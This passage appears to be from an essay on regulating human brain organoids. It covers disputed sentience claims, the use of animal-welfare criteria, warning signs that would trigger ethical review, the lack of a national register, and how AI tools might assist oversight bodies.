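The facts are hard to describe neutrally. In 2022 one team claimed that neurons in a dish had exhibited "sentience" while playing a simple video game, and other scientists replied that the evidence didn't support the word. A model asked to summarise the field would have to decide whether to use such words, and its choice could affect what the members think they are regulating. Companies also train their models in how to discuss whether AI is conscious, and that training might influence what the models write about neural tissue.

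The choice of comparison matters even more. Some ethicists have proposed protecting organoids under the law on animal research, others according to the stage of fetal development they resemble. Britain has already extended legal protection to octopuses, crabs and lobsters, whose capacity to feel was uncertain, after a review tested them against eight criteria, some about the nervous system and others about behaviour. AI could apply those criteria to every published organoid experiment in a day. But an organoid has almost no way to behave, so it would fail the behavioural criteria even if it could feel. Commission members would have to decide whether the comparison was fair before they looked at the scores.

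Outsiders would struggle to check a rule based on sentience, because there is no agreed test for it. The working group suggested that guidance should identify warning signs that trigger closer ethical review without stopping the research. The features it thought might matter include connecting the tissue to outside systems, implanting it in an animal embryo, and trying to reproduce responses to pain. An inspector could verify the first two from laboratory records, much as an HFEA inspector can verify compliance with the 14-day limit. A limit on age alone would work less well, because scientists can make a young organoid more complex by joining it to others.

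In 2025 researchers joined four organoids to imitate the pathway that carries touch and pain signals to the brain. A program scanning project records for the warning signs should flag an experiment like that so that an ethics committee reviews it. The committee might well approve it, since nobody has shown that such tissue feels pain and the research could help people in pain.

The program would currently have few records to scan. The working group wants institutions to log every organoid project, but there is no obvious body to run a national register, and without a law nobody could make laboratories report to it. One Swiss company rents out remote access to living neural cultures for about $1,000 a month, and its customers don't have to disclose what they are doing.

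The British public has not been consulted yet either. In an American study, some participants felt that tissue donors remained connected to organoids grown from their cells. A model could have helped anticipate this reaction, but the alliance can't use one to find out how many British donors share it or to give consent on their behalf.
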